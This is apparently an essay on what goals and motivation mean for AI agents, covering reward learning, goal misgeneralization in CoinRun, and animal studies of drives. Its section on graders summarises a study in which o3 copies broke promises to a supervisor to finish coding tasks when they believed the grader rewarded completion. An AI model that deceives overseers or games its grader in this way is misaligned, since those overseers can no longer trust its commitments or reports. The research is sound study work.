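A devaluation test on a language model agent can easily prove very little. If the airline tells its rebooking assistant to stop offering lounge passes and the assistant stops, it has followed an instruction, which it could do without knowing which of its actions lead to lounge passes.

A better test would give the assistant an equivalent of the rats' lever. Suppose the assistant can send a passenger's complaint to either of two offices, whose meaningless names the tester picked at random. One office compensates passengers with lounge passes and the other with meal vouchers, and the assistant usually picks the first because passengers prefer the passes. After handling 50 complaints and seeing the results, it reads a notice that all the airline's lounges have closed for good. The notice mentions neither office. If the assistant sends the next complaint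 to the second office, it has combined what it learned about the offices with the news about the lounges.

During the test, both offices should reply only "complaint received". Otherwise, the assistant could complain to the first office, receive a useless pass and switch for that reason. In a control condition, a similarly worded notice should instead announce that meal vouchers are no longer valid, because any bad news might make the assistant try something different. The free food served the same purpose in Adams and Dickinson's experiment. The tester would also need to use invented forms of compensation in some runs, since the model's training data probably includes many texts in which people stop seeking something that has lost its value.

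What the test measures depends on where the assistant gets its knowledge of the offices. If the record of the 50 complaints is still in its prompt, the test measures how it uses that text. To test a disposition that the network acquired in training, the tester would have to train the network on the complaints, remove the record from the prompt and turn off learning before the notice arrives. She could also vary the number of complaints from 50 to 50,000 to see whether more training makes the assistant less sensitive to the notice, as it made Adams's rats less sensitive to the devaluation of their food.

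If the assistant keeps using the first office, the tester can run two checks to find out why. She can restart a copy of it from just after the notice and ask which office sends lounge passes. If the copy names the wrong office, it hasn't learned what the action causes. She can also offer another such copy a choice between a lounge pass and a meal voucher for the passenger. If that copy still takes the pass, it hasn't used the notice to update how it values the pass, much like a rat that has never tasted sugar while thirsty. If both copies answer correctly and the assistant still writes to the first office, it has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it to choose.

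## Goals as products of selection or training

If the assistant keeps writing to the first office after the lounges have closed, it fails the devaluation test, but an engineer can still explain what the habit is for. The assistant acquired it because writing to that office used to get passengers something they liked. Historical definitions of a goal rely on such explanations, which hold even when the behaviour no longer has the effects that led evolution or training to preserve it.

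### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful. Only the pumping is its function, since animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. In 1984 Ruth Millikan used histories of selection to explain how something can represent the world correctly or incorrectly.

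This approach distinguishes functions from side effects and allows something to have a function or goal that it fails to achieve. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. The salmon whose home stream has dried up can still have the stream as its goal, because reaching such streams let its ancestors breed. The definition also excludes the marble, because the fact that earlier marbles rolled to the bottom does not explain why this one is in the bowl.

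Wright's proposal is too broad. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recounts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. It would be odd to say that the leak's function is to poison people. Nicholas Shea therefore restricts functions to a few kinds of history, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build complicated abilities step by step, and no comparable process acts on the leak.

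But the heart has a function without pursuing anything, so a definition of a goal has to require more.

### A job for an inner state

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action can be governed by a thought only as a result of learning. One example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state goes along with red pellets, which taste good. Dretske says that the state thereby acquires the job of indicating red pellets, and the pecking becomes an action governed by a thought. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, it has made a mistake.

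Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin partly answers this by arguing that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This will persuade only people who already want to exclude thermostats, and Butlin grants that the requirement needs more defence. Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This was strange, since his book five years earlier had discussed networks that learn.

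### Why an image classifier has no goal

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning. For each picture, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network's numerical weights to make that label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity in the network came to occur in response to pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because it occurred with those pictures. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions as well as the bird does, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

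Reinforcement learning differs in two ways. The feedback is only a score, not the right answer, and the program's output affects what it sees next. So the program has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get higher scores.

Suppose that in a simple game the player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or fetch a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 10. A model-free learner can manage this by correcting each stored value by a fraction of

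reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (old value of this action),

where γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Let γ be 0.9, the fraction one half, and all values zero at the start. The first time the program fetches the key and opens the chest, the value of opening the chest rises to 5, while the value of fetching the key stays at 0. The second time, fetching the key leads to an action worth 5, so its value rises by half of 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. This already exceeds the coin's 1 point, and the program will now go for the key although the key has never earned it anything.

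Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and bases his definition on it. He counts a system as an agent with goals if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value. This process must take account of the consequences of the system's outputs, and its function must be to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

Under this definition, a planner like STRIPS isn't an agent, because it learns nothing. The two programs at the levers in the last section aren't agents either, because pressing a lever never changed the situation they faced next. (Problems of this sort are called bandit problems, after slot machines.) A program that fetches the key from stored values does qualify, even after its engineers switch learning off, and even though it would keep fetching the key for a while if the chest became worthless. Butlin says he isn't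 trying to draw the psychologists' line between goals and habits.

### Text first, reward later

A language model's training usually starts with predicting the next word of existing texts. Butlin argues that this gives it no goals, because its outputs don't affect its inputs during training. When someone uses the model to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it has never learned to exploit this.

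Developers then often apply reinforcement learning. Whether this gives the model a goal under Butlin's conditions depends on what counts as one output. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that answering a question can be treated as a one-step problem, in which the model receives a question, produces an answer and gets a reward. Described this way, it is a bandit problem, so the model acquires no goal. But if each word is a separate output, every word changes the next input and the reward depends on the whole sequence, so Butlin's conditions seem to be met. The training can be the same under both descriptions, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities.

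The word-by-word description seems better, because a model trained this way can learn to write intermediate steps that receive no reward themselves but make a correct answer more likely, much like fetching the key. The difficulty does not arise for a model trained to run code, read the error messages and try again, because its environment responds after each output.

### Whether every goal is a reward

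If reinforcement learning can give a model goals, those goals may still differ from the reward. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to equate the two. According to the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that this holds only for some goals. They draw on a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues, which treats a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. A reward function of the standard kind can express the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

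- Completeness: of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor.

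Abel and colleagues doubt that goals always satisfy completeness. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and still not regard them as equally good. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Many people prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of €1 million, a 10 per cent chance of €5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of €5 million to an 11 per cent chance of €1 million. If receiving nothing is worth 0, €1 million is worth a and €5 million is worth b, the first preference requires 0.11a > 0.10b and the second requires 0.11a < 0.10b. So no reward function could train a program to invest according to both preferences.

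Even if the hypothesis were true of every goal, so that a designer could write any goal down as a reward, a program trained on that reward might not end up with the goal.

### Whether every reward becomes a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a system with reward usually doesn't make it a reward optimizer, by which he means a system that reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can't do both. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm towards it. Training hasn't strengthened any computations about the button, because none have contributed to the robot's actions so far. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it.

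Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. Turner is answering the common argument that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward.

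His main counterexample is evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants, even though most people don't try to have as many as possible. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead treats surviving long enough to replicate as an organism's terminal goal, and keeping a steady temperature or swimming towards food as instrumental goals that serve it. The two descriptions are compatible if one is about the effect that selection favours and the other is about what the organism corrects its behaviour towards. For example, a bacterium adjusts its swimming in response to a chemical gradient rather than its number of offspring.

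*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes success metrics from target states, which diverge when training stops. A finished chess program may receive no reward, but it still tries to checkmate its opponents.

Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is plausible for a program that stores how much reward each situation brings and searches ahead for the largest total. But such a program acts on its stored estimates, so with learning switched off it would behave the same way even if real rewards stopped.

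Turner also hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, and he later acknowledged that this gap matters. His robot begins without any notion of reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may contain computations about them that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

### The coin at the end of the level

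Butlin and Turner argue mostly from how the algorithms work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what trained networks do when the reward and something that usually accompanies it are in different places. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The player gets 10 points for touching the coin and none for anything else.

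The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

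To distinguish this from incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' calculation for comparing agents with devices. On a simulated grid, they constructed one set of paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and another that mostly wandered at random. The calculated probability that an agent had produced the paths was above 99.9 per cent for the efficient set and about 7 per cent for the wandering set.

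"Run to the end" could still mean reaching the end wall or moving right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But its critic, the part that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on those estimates. So training rewarded touching the coin, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the network's moves took it to the right.

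In another experiment, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This result poses a difficulty for historical definitions because the object that earned the reward had always been both yellow and a line. The network's history therefore doesn't determine whether finding a yellow gem is a success or a mistake.

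Training can also turn a means into a goal. A third network was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned points for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

More varied training made the CoinRun network much more likely to go for the coin, even when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting network went to the coin wherever it was placed.

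### From coins to graders

Later work has explained part of this result and extended the question to language models. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place if situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, a network that always runs to the wall still gets 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, even if it misses the coin in that level. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward in any level. A network that misses the coin gets none of the reward in the unusual level, so it can't do well by this measure without learning to find the coin.

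In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models follow what they believe their grader rewards. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented memos and articles in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, so the copies couldn't simply imitate how other models behave.

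Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. Copies from early in the run broke it 40 per cent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24 per cent if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For copies from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

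As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could distinguish them. It mostly could, but for the version meant to please users, the result leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. They attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible, but it means that the method did not clearly identify a user-pleasing model on those tasks.

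The result is good evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to its grader. It doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the copies that broke their promise also finished the task. Højmark and colleagues add that their measure can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification.

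### Two histories for one network

Historical definitions face an old objection based on a thought experiment in which a perfect replica of a living adult emerges from a swamp by chance. The replica talks and reaches for coffee just as the original would, but it has learned nothing and has no ancestors. Butlin accepts that, on his view, the replica isn't an agent, at least not immediately.

Butlin applies the same view to software. Supervised learning can train a network to copy the moves of a program that learned by reinforcement. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its own training did not depend on the consequences of its moves.

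If a network's goal is whatever earned it reward in training, two identical networks can have different goals. Suppose two teams train the same network, with the same starting numbers and random choices, on levels where the coin is always at the end wall. One team's code gives 10 points for touching the coin, and the other's gives 10 points for reaching that spot at the end wall. Both rewards always arrive at the same moment, so training makes the same adjustments and produces two identical networks. Under this definition, the first network's goal is to get the coin and the second's is to reach the end. If both run past a coin in the middle of a new level, the same behavior counts as failure for the first network and progress toward its goal for the second.

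No test of the finished networks could tell them apart, so knowing their different histories doesn't help anyone predict what they will do next. Their histories can still matter. A defender of the historical view can point out that no test could tell a banknote from a perfect forgery either, yet only the banknote is money. History also gives the first team a good reason to say that its network has gone wrong. But it is clearer to say that the networks had different training targets, meaning the outcomes their training rewarded, and that they now pursue the same outcome.

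### Records and retraining

The training target is often the easier of the two to establish. A researcher with access to the training records can read the code that computed the reward and check whether any situation the system met separated the outcomes she is trying to distinguish. If none did, as with the yellow line, she can't tell from the records which outcome the system learned to pursue. For most commercial language models, only the developer has these records.

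Researchers can learn what produced a disposition by varying the training and comparing the results. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear and trained again. The networks kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. Each run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so they could train many variants, but retraining a large language model takes far more computation. Comparing saved copies from one training run takes less, though a later copy differs from an earlier one in more than its goals. Højmark and colleagues had to check, for example, whether their later copies had just learned the invented documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain the wider gap.

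Someone still has to test the finished system in a situation where the possible targets would lead to different behavior to find out which one it pursues. Suppose an airline's records show that its rebooking assistant earned high scores whenever a passenger left satisfied, and that every satisfied passenger also had a new booking. The assistant may have learned to make bookings or only to satisfy passengers. The airline can find out by making the booking system fail and checking whether the assistant tells the passenger that the booking went through.

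## What motivation adds, and whether it requires needs or feelings

Suppose the test shows that the rebooking assistant's goal is to make bookings. The airline still doesn't know what makes the assistant start, how hard it will try before it gives up, or which goal it will drop when two conflict. These are questions about motivation. Engineers have built programs that have motivation in this sense, and anyone can read the code to see how it works. Some biologists and philosophers reply that such programs aren't really motivated, because they have no needs or no feelings.

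### Drives and incentives

A rat that knows a lever delivers food may press it hundreds of times when hungry and ignore it after a meal. Psychologists measure this difference by requiring more presses for each successive pellet and recording when the rat quits, called the breakpoint. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, cite experiments in which the breakpoint rose with the rats' hunger and with the size of the reward.

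A tester can do something similar with a program. She could make the booking site fail repeatedly and count how many times the assistant tries to book a seat before giving up. If a programmer has capped the attempts at 20, a count of 20 only measures the cap, so she should also check whether the assistant tries harder for a stranded passenger than for one who would prefer a window seat.

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull explained motivation by drives. On his theory, an imbalance in the body creates a drive, and the animal acts to reduce it. But Keramati and Gutkin point out that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the need as much as eating does. Animals also seek out saccharin, which has no calories. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield want to revive Hull's theory in a new form.

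Other theories therefore stress incentives, meaning the attraction of the reward itself and of the cues that go with it, such as the smell of bread. Incentive salience theory combines the two ideas. According to Juechems and Summerfield, it holds that an animal may like sugar because it tastes good, but how much the animal wants sugar also depends on its hunger.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing. Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produces the pleasure of a reward. If so, a rat without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar.

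Measuring how much a rat eats can't test this, since a rat that eats less might enjoy food less or might no longer bother to go and get it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a way round this problem, in which the experimenter puts a taste directly into the rat's mouth and records how its face and mouth react. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, whether or not they would have gone to get the food. After researchers destroyed rats' dopamine cells with a toxin, the rats fed themselves less, but their reactions to tastes seemed not to change.

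Addiction also fits badly with the idea that dopamine is pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine were pleasure, addicts should then like their drugs more and might need less of them, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that nobody thought this described addiction accurately. Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" and that other systems produce "liking". For example, injecting an opioid into one small brain region makes rats react more positively to tastes.

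*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting", in the special sense marked by the quotation marks, can be unconscious and need not be directed at any goal. It differs from the ordinary desire that someone could report by saying "I want to stop gambling", and the two can conflict. "Liking" may be unconscious too. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, rats whose forebrains have been disconnected still make the characteristic faces at sweet tastes, as do infants born without most of the brain. These faces alone are therefore weak evidence of a feeling.

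Researchers still disagree about dopamine. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) reports that rats given dopamine blockers lick at sugar solution in shorter bursts, much as they do when the solution is weaker, which suggests that they enjoy it less. *Putting desire on a budget* cites evidence that dopamine doesn't change which food an animal prefers when food is free, but does change how hard it will work for the preferred food. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that it is more efficient for evolution if whatever specifies a reward makes the animal both work for it and respond emotionally to getting it. That is a reason to expect wanting and liking to go together, but it doesn't explain the rats that react to sugar normally and seldom seek it.

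If even rats can pursue something without enjoying it, a program's persistence is poor evidence that it enjoys anything. A program that feels no pleasure might still have motivation in the sense that Berridge measures.

### Five theories of desire

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of what it is to want something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out five main answers, which the table applies to wanting a cup of tea.

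| Theory | What it is to want tea | Whether software could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring tea | yes, if stored facts that guide action count as beliefs |
| Pleasure | to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have tea, and displeasure when one doesn't | only if software can feel |
| Goodness | to believe that tea is good, or for it to seem good | perhaps, if scoring an outcome highly counts as its seeming good |
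| Attention | for one's thoughts to keep returning to reasons for having tea | perhaps, if a program's repeated processing counts as thought |
| Learning | to use representations of tea to drive reward-based learning | yes, at least while it is learning |

The action theory is the most widely held. It refers to belief in order to exclude tics, since a tendency to stutter is not a desire to stutter. But a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may serve that way because of the belief, without wanting to lose the point. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, which is not true of the player's belief. A planner like STRIPS fits either version, because its goal list exists to make it take the steps that, according to its stored facts, will get the parcel to room 3.

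Critics object that people also do things only because they judge them good or obligatory. Someone can attend a school meeting out of duty and dread every minute. Some of these critics think pleasure is what distinguishes desire from duty. Galen Strawson argues that we can conceive of beings who can't act but feel pleased or displeased by what happens, and that such beings would have desires. The rats without dopamine are a partial real-life case. If they feel pleasure when they react to sugar, the pleasure theory implies that they want it, while the action theory implies that they don't if they won't go and get it. Opponents of the pleasure theory reply that pleasure usually comes from getting what one wants, and a cause can't be the same thing as its effect.

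The goodness theory has trouble explaining rats, which seem to want to escape from cats without having any idea of the good. The learning theory comes from Timothy Schroeder, who identifies desire with the brain mechanism that drives reward-based learning. It implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, which is hard to accept without his neuroscientific argument.

The learning theory also has odd results for software. In CoinRun, the game's code detected the coin and issued the reward, and the network ran to the wall. If that code counts as part of the system, the system wanted coins even while it ran past them. Otherwise, the network apparently never wanted coins, and it is unclear whether a finished network that no longer learns can want anything.

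### Motives as control

On the engineering view, motivation is whatever in a system starts, ranks, interrupts and ends its goals. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, developed this view in response to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that human thought, unlike any computer program, involves feelings and serves many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed that the programs of the time looked single-minded but thought designers could fix this.

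Simon assumed that a mind, like a computer of the period, can attend to only a few things at a time, so it needs rules for when to stop pursuing a goal. It can stop when it has achieved the goal, done well enough, run out of time, or failed at everything it tried. It then moves on to the next goal in the queue. A single goal can also include many conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating roast beef that he obtained legally. Simon adds that, at least in the short run, we could just as well say his goal is to dine in a dinner jacket.

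A system that only takes goals from a queue would react too slowly to an oncoming car, so it also needs a process that monitors for urgent needs during other work and can interrupt that work. Simon gave each bodily need a drive level that rises with the hours since the animal last satisfied it. When the level crosses a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts other activity. The level rises faster for needs with a smaller store in the body, so thirst becomes urgent sooner than hunger. Simon used "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time, and connected emotion with interruption. He assumed that feelings come from the bodily arousal that interruptions often cause, and largely left them out of his theory.

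Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) name Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher among those who developed this approach. Sloman distinguished how important a motive is from how insistent it is, meaning how readily it interrupts other activity. An itch can be very insistent without being important. The distinction is also useful for programs, since an assistant may rank a passenger's safety highest but have no process that interrupts a fare search when a safety notice arrives.

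There is a good case for the engineering view because it covers every part of the working definition of motivation, and a tester can check each part by changing a threshold or adding a competing goal. Simon also used it to make predictions about animals. If motivation affects learning by directing attention, an animal should learn about things irrelevant to its present goal mainly when no need is pressing, and he thought the experiments on rats in mazes agreed with this.

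### Rewards for curiosity

The needs in Simon's account must have a source, and so must the reward in reinforcement learning. A programmer can award points for reaching a destination, but there are no points in nature. An animal that eats an apple gets a taste, and its brain has to work out how much that taste is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

Animals also do things that bring no obvious reward. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reports that psychologists coined the phrase "intrinsic reward" after seeing monkeys spend long periods solving puzzles without being given a reward. Programmers have imitated this behavior by adding terms to a program's reward, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations or for learning.

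For example, a robot could predict what it will see next and get a reward equal to its prediction error, so that it seeks out surprises. Suppose it finds a television showing random static, where its error stays at 0.9, and a new toy, where its error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 as it plays. It will watch the television for ever. If the reward is the *fall* in its error, the robot gets nothing from the television, but gets 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0 from the toy. It plays with the toy until there is nothing more to learn and then moves on.

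This behaviour looks like curiosity and boredom, and the reward doesn't require anyone outside the robot to score its actions. But a programmer still chose the formula. Juechems and Summerfield note that such rewards usually supplement an external reward, so they only partly explain where rewards come from.

### Drives with numbers

Keramati and Gutkin answer the question by defining reward in terms of the body. Each variable that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has a set point. Drive is the distance of the body's current state from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

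reward = drive before − drive after.

In the simplest case there is one variable, and drive is the gap between its current level and its set point. Suppose a rat's set point is 20 units of water and it has 12, so its drive is 8. If it drinks 3 units, its drive falls to 5 and the reward is 3. If it already has 20 units and drinks 3 more, its drive rises from 0 to 3 and the reward is −3. The reward for the same drink changes with how much water the rat already has, without any retraining.

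This version is too simple, since 3 units of water are worth as much to a rat that is 4 units short as to one that is 8 short. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

drive = (sum of each gap<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>,

where n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. To keep the arithmetic easy, let n be 4 and m be 2, so that with one variable the drive is the gap squared. For the rat that is 8 short, drinking 3 units cuts the drive from 64 to 25, a reward of 39. For the rat that is 4 short, it cuts the drive from 16 to 1, a reward of 15.

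Under the formula, a large need also reduces the reward for meeting a smaller one. If the rat that is 4 units short of water is also 10 units short of food, its drive is √(4<sup>4</sup> + 10<sup>4</sup>) = 101.3. Drinking 3 units reduces this to 100.0, so the reward drops from 15 to about 1.3. Real animals behave similarly. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The formula also produces caution. The rat 8 units short of water gets a reward of 39 from a certain 3 units, but an average of only 30 from a coin toss between 6 units and nothing.

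Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose again that drive is simply the gap, and that a rat is 5 units short and can take one of two routes. On the first, the gap goes straight to 0 and stays there for two more steps, so the rewards are 5, 0 and 0. On the second, it goes to 10, stays at 10 and then falls to 0, so the rewards are −5, 0 and 10. Both add up to 5, so without discounting the rat would score the same however thirsty it became on the way, as long as it drank enough in the end. But if each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first route still totals 5, while the second totals −5 + 0.81 × 10 = 3.1.

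A thermostat reacts only once the room is too cold, but an animal that learns from these rewards can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated animals learned to do the same. The theory also predicts that a real animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas a rival theory treats such anticipation as only a reflex.

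The theory needs an important correction, because in another experiment thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that put the same water straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of what the food or drink will do, based largely on taste. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin. So even in their theory, the animal is motivated by an estimate that can be wrong.

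*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses rewards of this kind to train artificial agents. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set points for things like money, moral worth and professional status. If so, a set point doesn't have to concern survival, and a programmer could give an email assistant a set point of zero unanswered messages. The assistant would then have a drive, in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, whenever there were unanswered messages, though critics of the engineering view would say that this isn't a need.

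### Whether logic can end in a want

Daniel McShea, who proposed the field theory of goal-directedness, argues in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions. Since a chain of pure logic can conclude only with a proposition, he concludes that a machine that runs on pure logic will never want anything.

For example, a program may infer from its stored facts that the battery is at 10 per cent, that the charger is in the kitchen and that going there would fill the battery, and still do nothing. Adding the sentence "the battery ought to be full" doesn't help, because the program could store that too without acting on it. Something other than another stored sentence has to make the program act.

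This is a good argument against the idea that a want is the conclusion of an inference. It is less effective against computers, because a running computer is a physical thing too. In one of Simon's systems, a drive that crosses its threshold interrupts the current task, and that interruption is an event, regardless of what sentences the program stores. McShea thinks human wanting probably involves a neural field that guides a mechanism inside it, as the sound from a ship guides a torpedo. He allows that the containment could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he suspects goal-direction works better with physical containment, which may require a new kind of hardware.

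### Something to lose

Another objection is that even if a machine can be pushed towards an outcome, there may be no reason for the outcome to matter to it. Defenders of self-maintenance accounts, such as Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, base goals on how an organism keeps itself in existence. Barandiaran and Rama summarise the reasoning in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to stay organised, and it uses that energy to make and repair the parts that obtain it. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins depend on its doing so, and the heart depends on them.

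On this view, the standard for success and failure comes from the organism. A heart that stops has failed by its body's standard, whatever anyone thinks. On Butlin's historical view, the replica from the swamp isn't an agent at first, but on a self-maintenance view its heart has a function from the first beat.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also put success and failure at the centre of goal-directedness. A goal-directed action has to happen when the organism requires it and not at other times. Blood, for example, should clot at a wound but not in a healthy artery. The cells that start the clotting detect injuries only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that they normally meet only when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, and argue that mistakes and mimicry are possible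 because the marker and the thing it stands for can each occur without the other. The candle near the thermostat in section 3 causes the same kind of mistake, but a cold room is a problem only for the people in it, while an unwanted clot can kill the animal itself.

Hill and colleagues don't require consciousness or intention for goal-directedness. They also accept that some goals don't serve the individual's survival, since some animals sacrifice themselves. So their account supports the idea that a goal needs a standard of correctness, but it doesn't show that the standard must always be staying alive.

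Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next one more likely. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that many interdependent habits can form an identity with conditions for its own survival. An action then succeeds or fails by its effects on that network of habits. They count behaviour as goal-directed only if the system starts an action in relation to the goal, adjusts it when something gets in the way, and ends it appropriately, whether by recognising success, persisting or giving up. They describe these networks as embedded in living bodies, but the structure doesn't obviously require cells, so a robot with the right kind of habits might have it.

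### The robot that keeps itself charged

A robot vacuum cleaner would have a drive, by the behavioural measures that psychologists apply to rats, if its set point were a full battery and it learned from Keramati and Gutkin's rewards. As its battery ran down, it would work harder to reach the charger and stop cleaning the carpet. It would learn to charge before a big job, and if someone blocked the kitchen door, it would look for another way in.

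The robot is a reasonable answer to McShea's argument about logic, since its low battery physically changes what it does. It is a weaker answer to the self-maintenance accounts, because charging the battery doesn't rebuild the robot's wheels. The robot could sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and work as well as before once recharged, but a rat left without food for that long would have decayed. A programmer could also reverse one sign in the code, and the robot would then seek an empty battery just as persistently. The owner would consider that a fault, but it is hard to say why it would be a fault for the robot.

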